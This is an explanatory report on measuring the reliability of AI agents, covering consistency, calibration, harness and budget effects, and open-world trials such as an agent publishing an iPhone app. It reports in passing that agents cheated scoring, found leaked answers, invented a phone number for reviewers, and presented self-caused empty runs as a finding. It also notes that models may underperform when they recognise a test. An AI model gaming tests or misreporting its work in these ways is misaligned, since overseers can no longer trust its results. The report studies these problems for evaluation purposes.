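The comparison between faults and rewordings is not entirely fair, because the faults were mild. The paper's code selects each tool call for a fault with a probability of 0.2, then retries it up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Agents therefore saw faults in only about 2% of their calls, and a run with ten calls had a four-in-five chance of containing none. The high scores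 show that agents can handle an occasional fault, but not whether they can handle a tool that fails one time in five.

A different weakness is that some rewordings changed the task. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, which removes most of the puzzle. Other rewordings may have lost a detail and made a question harder. GPT-4o wrote all the rewordings, and the automatic filter removed only leftover formatting and texts shorter than ten characters.

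A disturbance can also change which tasks an agent completes and still leave its robustness score at 1, because the formula compares averages. If a new wording made agent A fail the task it used to complete and complete the task it used to fail, its average would still be 50% and its score would be 1. But the bookkeeper, who had learned which jobs to give it, would now choose the wrong ones.

Varying the strength of the disturbance would be more informative, because it would show where performance starts to fall. Gupta (2026) proposes such a test in *ReliabilityBench*, combining repeated runs with graded changes to the task and graded levels of infrastructure failure. The result could be a curve like those Voudouris and colleagues recommend. Rabanser and colleagues defined four strengths of rewording, from synonyms to realistic typing, but their main results use only the last.

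### Whether an agent can tell that it has failed

An agent that fails one job in five is much more useful if it can flag the failures. Calibration and discrimination describe different parts of this ability. Suppose agents C and D each reconcile ten sets of invoices and get seven right:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven correct jobs | 70% | 60% |
| Confidence on the three wrong jobs | 70% | 50% |
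| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.81 |

C is perfectly calibrated, since it reports 70% and is right 70% of the time. The bookkeeper can therefore expect about three mistakes, but won't know where to look for them. D's percentages are misleading, because its 60% jobs are always right and its 50% jobs are always wrong, but anyone who checks its three least confident results will find every mistake. D is also easier to fix. After a few months of records, the bookkeeper will know that 60% means right and 50% means wrong, whereas no adjustment to C's constant 70% can separate good results from bad ones. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate good results from bad ones, and it rates the two agents almost equally, so it is a poor guide for someone who needs to know which results to check.

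Calibration has improved in recent models. The best-calibrated agent on GAIA scored 0.97 for calibration with an accuracy of 68.5%, far better than if it had always reported full confidence. Anthropic's models were especially well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has hardly changed and has worsened in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.57 for discrimination, little better than guessing, while the least accurate agent scored 0.73.

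Gemini 3.5 Flash's results also show how a respectable calibration score can mislead. Its calibration scores were 0.79 on GAIA and 0.81 on τ-bench, and its accuracies were 79.2% and 80.8%. An agent with the same accuracy would have got the same calibration scores by reporting 100% confidence every time. Gemini's discrimination scores were 0.57 and 0.52, so its confidence ratings would barely help the bookkeeper choose which results to check.

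Rabanser and colleagues asked for these ratings after the agent had finished, when it could look back over errors and missing information. The ratings can therefore help a user decide which results to check, but not which jobs to hand over. For that, the user needs a prediction made in advance, such as one based on task demands. Other methods, such as having a separate model review the run or examining the probabilities inside the network, might detect failures better. The researchers chose self-assessment because ordinary users of commercial models can't see those probabilities, and the other methods add cost or need training data.

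### Few tasks and few runs

The consistency scores are too high as estimates of future behaviour, because a handful of runs can agree by chance. If a task is a pure coin toss, its true consistency is 0, but five runs can't split evenly. The best possible split is 3 to 2, which scores 0.04, and the average score over many sets of five runs is 0.2. In general, if the true consistency is C and there are K independent runs, the expected score is

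C + (1 − C) / K

Princeton's researchers keep this version of the formula because they want to describe the runs they observed. That is reasonable for a description, but a buyer wants an estimate of what would happen in other runs.

The bias may be larger on τ-bench, where the published figures fit three runs per task better than five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which is three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs of each would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage. The consistency scores also fit three runs. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.83 means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results, and correcting for the bias would lower the score to about 0.74. Claude 3 Haiku, released two years earlier, would have had mixed results on seven tasks, two more than GPT-5.5.

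An earlier mistake had instead lowered the scores. The preprint's formula gave a task 0 unless every run ended the same way, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers independently spotted the error. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 0.30 to 0.75. With the corrected formula and a slightly different set of models, the range is 0.55 to 0.87.

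Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, so a buyer's impression would depend on which benchmark they saw. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the same four dimensions, warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge. It also proposes adding recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. Recoverability matters because a wrong payment, for example, is less of a worry if somebody can reverse it.

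Each benchmark had only one harness, and other harnesses could produce different results. In their own audit, the researchers found that their GAIA harness made agents fail every task involving an Excel file because a software component was missing. The harness also gave agents access to a file containing the correct answers, and some agents found copies of the answers online. The researchers fixed these faults for the final version.

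The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken a rule and how badly. Such a judge can miss violations or report ones that did not happen. Its verdicts still suggest a large improvement on τ-bench, with violations in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs and 6% of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 implies an average severity of 0.6, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. That average probably comes from about five runs.

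### Would a better agent make these measures unnecessary?

An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time, so reliability might be expected to improve without separate work as agents get better. The dashboard offers some support for this. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest overall reliability scores, though the Brier score guarantees some of that overlap.

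Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only as accuracy approaches 100%, and current models are far from that on realistic tasks. At lower levels, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. In a milder case from their data, two agents with an average accuracy of about 50% had outcome consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67.

The accuracy an agent needs depends on the job. In their blog post, the researchers suggest that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stops mattering. At 99% accuracy per invoice, a firm with three hundred invoices a month would have about three unexplained errors a month. At 99.9%, it would have about one every three months, which a small company might well accept.

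They also concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This expectation is their judgement, not a result of the study. The study includes no models released after May 2026, so it can't show whether later agents have followed the trend.

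Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't offer the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt less well when something unexpected happens. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can weight each measure to suit their purpose, or leave it out.

The objection applies mainly to measures that compare actions. Outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeded, so a tool that produces different but acceptable ideas on every run still scores 1. Whether an agent opens the bank statement or the invoices first might not matter to a bookkeeper, but it might matter to an auditor who has to retrace the agent's work.

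How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether anyone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because programmers review their suggestions. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the rest may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable for paying suppliers without review.

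## Experiments that change the agent's tools, instructions and effort

An agent's score also depends on its setup, including which harness it uses, what instructions testers add and how much it may spend. A poor score may therefore mean that the agent can't do the job, or only that the setup was bad. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation, the search for a system's best setup.

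### Elicitation step by step

Suppose a tester has 60 bookkeeping jobs. The tester sets 40 aside and uses the other 20, the development set, to try things out. The steps below are based on guidelines METR wrote in 2024.

1. Choose a harness. The tester runs the available harnesses on the development set and keeps the best one.
2. Sort the failures. A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work for any task, such as a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. In between are trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task may harm another. An agent that checks every step, for example, may run out of budget.
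3. Fix all the spurious failures, try to reduce the others, and repeat until the main types of failure have been dealt with.
4. Set a budget, such as a limit on money, time or the amount of text the model may process.
5. Run the 40 held-out jobs. If a spurious failure turns up, the tester fixes it and reruns the job, or counts it as a success. Real failures stand.

Testing on the held-out jobs helps detect a setup that fits only the quirks of the first 20. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the held-out jobs as a warning sign. It described the guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

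Faults in the setup are common. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined records of agents working on three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, though some of these obstacles may not have caused the failure.

Step 5 gives second chances only to failures, so it can only raise the score. This suits METR, which wants to find out what a model could do for someone determined to get the most from it. METR even counts ethical refusals as spurious failures, since a little extra training would probably remove them.

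Testers could be trying to measure any of three things. The first is the best performance anybody could get from a model, which matters most for safety. The second is the performance a typical user gets, which requires knowing how users set up their agents. The third is the performance of one named configuration, which is the easiest to measure and the most useful to a buyer who can install it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) similarly says that limited elicitation may be enough to assess what an unskilled attacker could do, but that a sophisticated attacker calls for thorough elicitation. Even thorough elicitation can underestimate a model, because the model may perform below its ability when it recognises a test.

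### Changing the harness

Some published scores suggest that the harness strongly affects an agent's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, in one harness and 55.4% in another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that, on the public leaderboard of the older SWE-bench, a typical model's scores varied by 15.6 percentage points across harnesses, while a typical harness's scores varied by 12.0 points across models.

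Leaderboards are weak evidence for this because different teams choose what to submit and when. Resubmitting the same named model and harness changed the score by a median of 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, three submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

Three experiments used more careful comparisons. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture of business, programming and other tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) mainly used programming tasks.

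| Study | Design | Usual gap between harnesses | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 10 models, 7 harnesses, 274 tasks | 5.0–9.5 points between best and worst | 39.2 points |
| Liu and Han | 7 models, 3 harnesses, up to 492 programming tasks | Under 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons on the larger task set | 14 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses, 642 tasks | 0.9 and 1.7 points between best and worst | 7.5 points |

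Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, and the best of seven single runs would beat the worst by chance even if the harnesses were equally good. Liu and Han measured this chance variation by rerunning agents with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness and 26% for a change of model. On the larger task set, one of their runs alone would have shown a statistically significant lead of 3.4 points for one harness, but over two runs the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

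Dan and colleagues found that the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Their agents solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so changing the model or the harness could not affect success much.

The exceptions are large enough to matter to a buyer and hard to predict. On the larger task set, Liu and Han found that the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than two others when running the model Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not let the model continue when a reply reached the length limit. Yet OpenCode was the best of the seven harnesses that Yao and colleagues tested with the same model. A result for one pairing of harness and model may therefore not hold for that pairing on different tasks.

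How far different harnesses agree on the ranking of models also seems to depend on the kind of work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated agreement at 0.85 for reproducing the results of research papers but 0.15 for using websites, though both estimates have wide margins of error. Kapoor and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the same web benchmark, where Anthropic's models did better with one browser harness and OpenAI's with another.

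Harnesses can also greatly affect cost, which depends on how many tokens the model processes. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At each step, Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, while the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The lighter harness isn't always cheaper, because some models take more steps with it. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per task than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

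### Adding instructions

Users can also give an agent folders of written guidance, usually called skills, to consult while it works. Each skill covers one kind of task and sometimes includes scripts or templates. The bookkeeper might write one explaining how the firm treats late invoices and which differences are too small to report.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without suitable skills. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the nine tasks in finance and economics, success rose from 19.1% to 33.3%.

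These gains probably overstate what most users would get. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also provided suitable skills for each task, whereas users have to choose from a public stock they estimate at about two million. Even with suitable skills, success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because a skill prescribed a needlessly elaborate procedure. Compact skills raised success by 19.0 points, but the longest and most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7.

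When Li and colleagues asked agents to write their own skills, success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills in the three combinations they tested. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some put effort into writing skills and had too little left for the task, and some followed confident but wrong advice. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the harm is uncertain. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the benchmark's developers had replaced some tasks between releases and changed the instructions, skills or files of others, so the two versions can't be compared directly.

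Other additions have had disappointing results. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) tested web agents with software that stores lessons from earlier tasks. On the WebArena benchmark, an agent without any such software had the highest average success rate with each of the three models tested and used the fewest tokens with two of them.

### Allowing more effort

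Too small a token budget can make a capable agent look incapable. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to writing 115,000 tokens per run succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts to build a simulation. With a limit of 230,000 tokens, it succeeded in 32 of 62. The larger budget also cut the energy used per solved task by at least a factor of eight, because the agent no longer spent nearly all its effort on runs that stopped before producing anything.

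In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect more broadly at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models between 10 and 1,000 times the usual token limits on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Success rates kept rising well beyond the usual limits on difficult mathematics, expert questions and command-line work, but rose less on some other benchmarks. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a fixed small budget can hide part of the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success as a curve over a range of budgets.

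In half of the main runs, the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct and could try again if it was wrong. The bookkeeper can't give an agent this kind of feedback, so the results without it are a better guide to how well an agent would reconcile invoices.

More effort doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. Larger budgets had different effects in two studies that tested different models on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points when it could spend more than $0.80 per attempt. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model. A larger budget presumably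 helps only if the model is still making progress when it reaches the limit of the smaller budget.

In Benchek and colleagues' accounting tests, raising the budget had a far larger effect than changing the harness. This may not hold for other work, so a buyer has to try at least two budgets to find out.

### The cost of a success

A success rate is incomplete without its cost, because an agent can often raise its score by spending more. *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by some of the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, was an early call for comparisons that control for cost. It showed that simple strategies, such as calling a model repeatedly, could match elaborate agents on a programming benchmark for much less money.

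The average cost of a success is c/p, where c is the average cost of an attempt and p is the success rate. In Liu and Han's runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost an average of 1.95 yuan per attempt and succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, or 4.28 yuan per success. OpenCode cost an average of 0.54 yuan per attempt and succeeded in 36 of 90, or about 1.35 yuan per success. OpenCode appears to cost about a third as much per success, and the difference in success rates is small enough that it could be due to chance.

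The formula leaves out the cost of checking the work. If checking each attempt costs v, each success costs (c + v)/p. When v is 10 yuan, the two harnesses cost almost the same, about 26 yuan per success. If checking costs more than 10 yuan per attempt, and the small difference in success rates is real, the harness that looked three times as expensive becomes cheaper. When a person has to check the work, a slightly higher success rate can be worth far more than a lower bill from the model's provider.

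Kapoor and colleagues compared accuracy and cost on nine benchmarks, and on eight of them a cheaper run was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. They also note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a report should give token counts as well as the cost in money. It should also give the date, the versions of the model and harness, the reasoning setting, any added skills and the spending limit.

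### Testing whether an agent is general

*AI Agents That Matter* also argued that held-out tests should match how general an agent claims to be. If a developer says an agent reconciles invoices, testers should hold back some invoices. If the developer says it can do any office work, they should hold back whole kinds of work, because an agent could do well on new invoices and still fail to plan a delivery route.

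ICLR Blogposts' *Ready For General Agents?*, an essay from the 2026 blog track of a machine-learning conference, applies this idea to the software in which agents work. It sorts current tests into four levels and argues that a fifth is missing:

| Level | What testers can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test a model's skills with written questions and answers | GSM8K |
| 2 | Test an agent in one interactive environment | τ-bench, SWE-bench |
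| 3 | Compare models across several environments, each with its own agent | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
| 4 | Run the same agent in many environments through one fixed interface | BrowserGym, Harbor |
| 5 | Run the same agent in many environments through whatever interface it normally uses | None yet |

An interface is the channel through which an agent observes and acts, and it differs between benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent exchanges messages with a customer. In WebArena, it clicks and scrolls through web pages, and in Terminal-Bench, it types commands. An agent designed for conversation can't click on anything until a programmer writes an adapter, which is software that translates between the agent and the benchmark.

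The programmer does much of the adapting before the test starts, so the score doesn't measure how well the agent would have managed alone. A poor adapter can also greatly lower a good agent's score. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A single fixed interface, as at level 4, makes comparisons easier but puts agents designed for another interface at a disadvantage.

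The essay proposes a "meta-protocol", a standard description of each task, the available actions, what the agent can observe and when the task ends. Agents could receive it through their usual interface. The environment would provide documentation but no hints about strategy, and testers would measure how efficiently an agent finds out what it needs to know. The bookkeeper could similarly give an agent an unfamiliar accounting program with its manual, then record how much time and help it needs to produce its first correct reconciliation.

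This is still a proposal. Someone would have to translate the standard description for each interface, and a bad translation could distort results just as a bad adapter does now. The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is also less clear than it looks in the table. According to the essay, Harbor can't test Claude Code as its makers intended, but Liu and Han used a later version of Harbor to run Claude Code with its own tools.

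General agents may also be somewhat less accurate than specialised ones. Kapoor and colleagues compared one general harness with task-specific harnesses on two benchmarks, and the task-specific ones won 20 of 24 comparisons. But the essay cites a minimal coding agent that scored 65%, compared with 67% for a specialised agent using the same model, at about a seventh of the cost.

### Change after release

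An agent can change within days of a test. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied five coding harnesses in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* and found that some released more than two new versions a day. Many harnesses update automatically unless the user turns this off. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers also replace a model with another under the same name without telling anyone.

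Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model to see what harness updates do. Each release attempted 50 programming tasks twice. Success averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend, although tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. One release, published a day after its predecessor, had the same success rate but used 52% more tokens. It had passed all the project's automated checks, which tested the code but not how well the agent worked.

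Individual releases scored between 23% and 39%, a spread that Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute to changes in the harness. Much of that spread could be chance. Two runs of the same task disagreed 12.3% of the time, and at that rate the scores of 35 equally good releases would probably span about 10 percentage points.

A model update can have different effects in different harnesses. When Liu and Han replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its successor, V4.1-Flash, the number of hard tasks OpenCode solved rose from 19 of 45 to 27 in each of two runs. With mini-SWE-agent, the older model solved 22, and the newer one solved 21 in one run and 20 in the other. So even if a vendor is right that a new model is better in general, it may not be better for a particular customer.

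Memory makes the problem harder, because two agents with the same version number can behave differently after months of storing notes about different firms. If the bookkeeper's agent has stored a wrong payment term for a supplier, a test of a fresh installation would not reveal it, so the test has to use a copy of the agent's memory.

The bookkeeper should retest after any change to the model, harness, tools, permissions, skills or spending limit, and after large changes to the agent's memory. Providers may not announce changes, so regular retests also make sense. A sudden change in tokens per job is another good reason to retest, and it is easy to spot because nobody has to grade the work.

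A retest can be fairly small if it uses jobs that the agent almost always gets right, which are better than hard jobs for detecting a decline. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 hard tasks would detect a 13-point difference between two agents only about half the time. Suppose the bookkeeper instead keeps 45 past jobs on which the agent succeeds 99% of the time. If nothing has changed and the jobs are independent, three or more failures will occur in only about 1% of retests. If the success rate has dropped to 90%, they will occur in about 84%. Dan and colleagues similarly recommend investigating failures on tasks in their benchmark that all recent systems solve.

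## Trials on real work, by agents alone and with people

A retest on old invoices is easy to grade because the bookkeeper already knows the answers. Closing the accounts for a whole year is harder to test. The agent may have to log in to a bank's website, write to a supplier and wait three days for a reply, and an accountant will have to judge the result. Some researchers now give agents long jobs like this and observe how they do. Others study how much faster people work with an agent's help.

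### Jobs that don't fit in a benchmark

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term open-world evaluation for a test in which an agent carries out a long, real task outside a prepared test environment. The paper introduces CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry plan to run a new test every month or two.

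Benchmarks may make agents look better than they are. A benchmark needs exactly specified tasks that a program can score, and such tasks are also the easiest to train models on. Harbor, for instance, is used both to run benchmarks and to train models. Scores can therefore rise faster than an agent's ability to handle the vague instructions and surprises that benchmarks mostly leave out.

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent may fail a task it could otherwise complete because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Budgets also limit what benchmarks can show. Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude build a compiler for the programming language C, and few testers could afford that for each of several hundred tasks.

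An open-world test typically has five features. The agent works in a real setting, the task would take a person days or weeks, the test has only one or a few tasks, people may step in when the agent gets stuck, and the testers judge the run mainly by reading the log of what the agent did. No single feature is essential, so Carlini's compiler counts although the agent worked in a sealed environment. A 2025 experiment in which Claude played the video game Pokémon Red also counts. Claude stayed stuck in one part of the game for nearly 80 hours, while most children finish the whole game in about 25.

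### Publishing an app

For the first CRUX test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Other tests had already examined whether agents can write code. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could handle the rest of the job, which includes obtaining security certificates, posting a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing Apple's review.

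They used Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw and gave it a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. They told the agent that they were testing it and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely ask for help with things like CAPTCHAs. They feared that without this explanation the agent might avoid asking even when it should.

The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, post the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app 10 days later. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Most of the rest was spent checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to check, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

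People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's requirements or faults in the setup, such as a login step that only a person could approve and a crash of the harness. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details it already had. A researcher suggested a way forward, but the agent eventually resumed work by finding a different key.

The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one, and the researchers noticed only when they reread the logs. In the finished app, the sound switch doesn't work, and one of the store screenshots has obvious formatting errors. An automatic test of whether the app was on sale would have recorded a pass without detecting any of these problems.

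### What a single run can show

One success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent with a 5% chance of completing a task would still complete it in one run out of 20, on average. For a bookkeeper with one set of accounts to close, the difference between a 5% and a 95% chance matters most.

The agent's success rate matters much less to Apple. If a spammer's agent got only one app in 20 past the reviewers, each published app would cost about $500 in submissions at $25 each, plus the cost of waiting for replies. Kapoor and colleagues designed CRUX to give early warnings of this kind, for which it is enough to know that an agent can do something at all. They told Apple about the result a month before publishing it.

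Single runs are a poor way to compare two agents, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than the two agents' results differ. Repeating a test later is also difficult, because Apple may change its rules and an agent attempting the same task next year could find the first attempt's published logs online.

When a person helps an agent, it is harder to tell how much of the result is the agent's own work. In one experiment the paper describes, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and produced solutions that cheated the scoring. One of them succeeded with a person guiding it, and the network could solve problems unlike those it had trained on.

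Kapoor and colleagues recommend practices that address some of these problems. Testers should do practice runs first, decide when people may step in, and record each intervention and the reason for it. They should report the cost, study the logs, and publish them so that others can look for mistakes. A second agent could watch the first as it works, which might have caught the invented phone number in time. Even so, the log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so nobody can be sure they have found every problem.

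They also advise testers to say exactly what they are measuring. Carlini's compiler could compile Linux, a large operating system, but some users complained that it failed on the simplest program without extra setup. It was impressive evidence that an agent can work for a long time on a well-defined project, but much weaker evidence that an agent can produce software people would want to use. Much of the public argument arose because people judged the compiler by different standards.

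A single closely watched run can still be very useful to a buyer like the bookkeeper, who doesn't need a result that other firms can reproduce. If the bookkeeper watches the agent close one month's accounts and notes each mistake and request for help, the notes will show which parts of the job need supervision.

### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, has given agents its own staff's work, a test that falls between a benchmark and an open-world test. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do three of his tasks, including writing an article and moving another one onto Epoch's website. It failed all three. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives Ho's reasons for the trial. Models had caught up with industry experts on GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks, soon after its release, yet the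 economic effects of AI remained small.

A larger trial followed in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

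Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. A score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfies, and 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, both 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have satisfied mainly the easier items. Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

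In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch on 17 November, Hong (2026) again tested six models and graded their work by hand. None reached the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

That 17-point gap is striking because the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, where Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A buyer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. Luck could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because with 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, one lucky run could raise a model's average by at most 9 points. The gap may also partly reflect Epoch's preferences, since another employer might care less about a clean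 chart and more about something GPT-6.2 Astra does well.

No model passed any task, but before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing the remaining ones, even after they have taken over much of the job.

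In October, models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small pilot experiment on other models, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these empty runs as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

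Hong found similar weaknesses in November. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results.

The models in Hong's study also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for anyone hoping to save money by using models as graders, because a model that can't detect what makes the human designer's chart better will give its own chart a high mark.

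### Work that passes the tests

In August 2025, METR compared automatic grading with holistic grading, in which a person judges the work as a whole. It gave 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers read the code and found none of it ready to add to the project without changes. The central function often worked, and the usual problems were missing documentation, too few tests and untidy code.

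This small study tested a model that is now long out of date, so we can learn little about current agents from its figures. But the same problem affects other tests. Kapoor and colleagues note that project maintainers would reject most of the solutions that pass on SWE-bench.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People, rather than automatic tests, compare each result with one that a paid professional produced. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the index's launch matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge tuned on the work of older models, but its scores for newer models were far too high.

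Any measure built on automatic tests therefore needs a more modest description. A four-hour time horizon on such tests means that an agent has an even chance of passing them on a four-hour task. The horizon for work that an employer would accept without changes may be much shorter. The two horizons may grow at similar rates if the share of passing work that people would accept stays the same, but the gap could widen if developers train models mainly to pass tests.

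Testers can estimate how much of an agent's work is acceptable, rather than just able to pass automatic tests, without grading everything by hand. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its tasks, and an expert reads a random sample of 50 passes and would accept 30 of them. The estimated rate of acceptable work is then 0.8 × 30/50, or 48%. The expert should also read some of the failures, because an automatic test can reject good work.

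### Timing people with and without AI

An agent can save people time even if its work always needs changes before anyone would accept it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system improves people's performance, and they measure it by comparing people who have the system with people who have a different one or none.

METR's first experiment of this kind ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Meanwhile, METR's tests of agents working alone showed rapid progress. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker explains that those tests measure whether an agent can finish a task by itself, while the experiment measures what happens when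 developers can use AI in their existing work.

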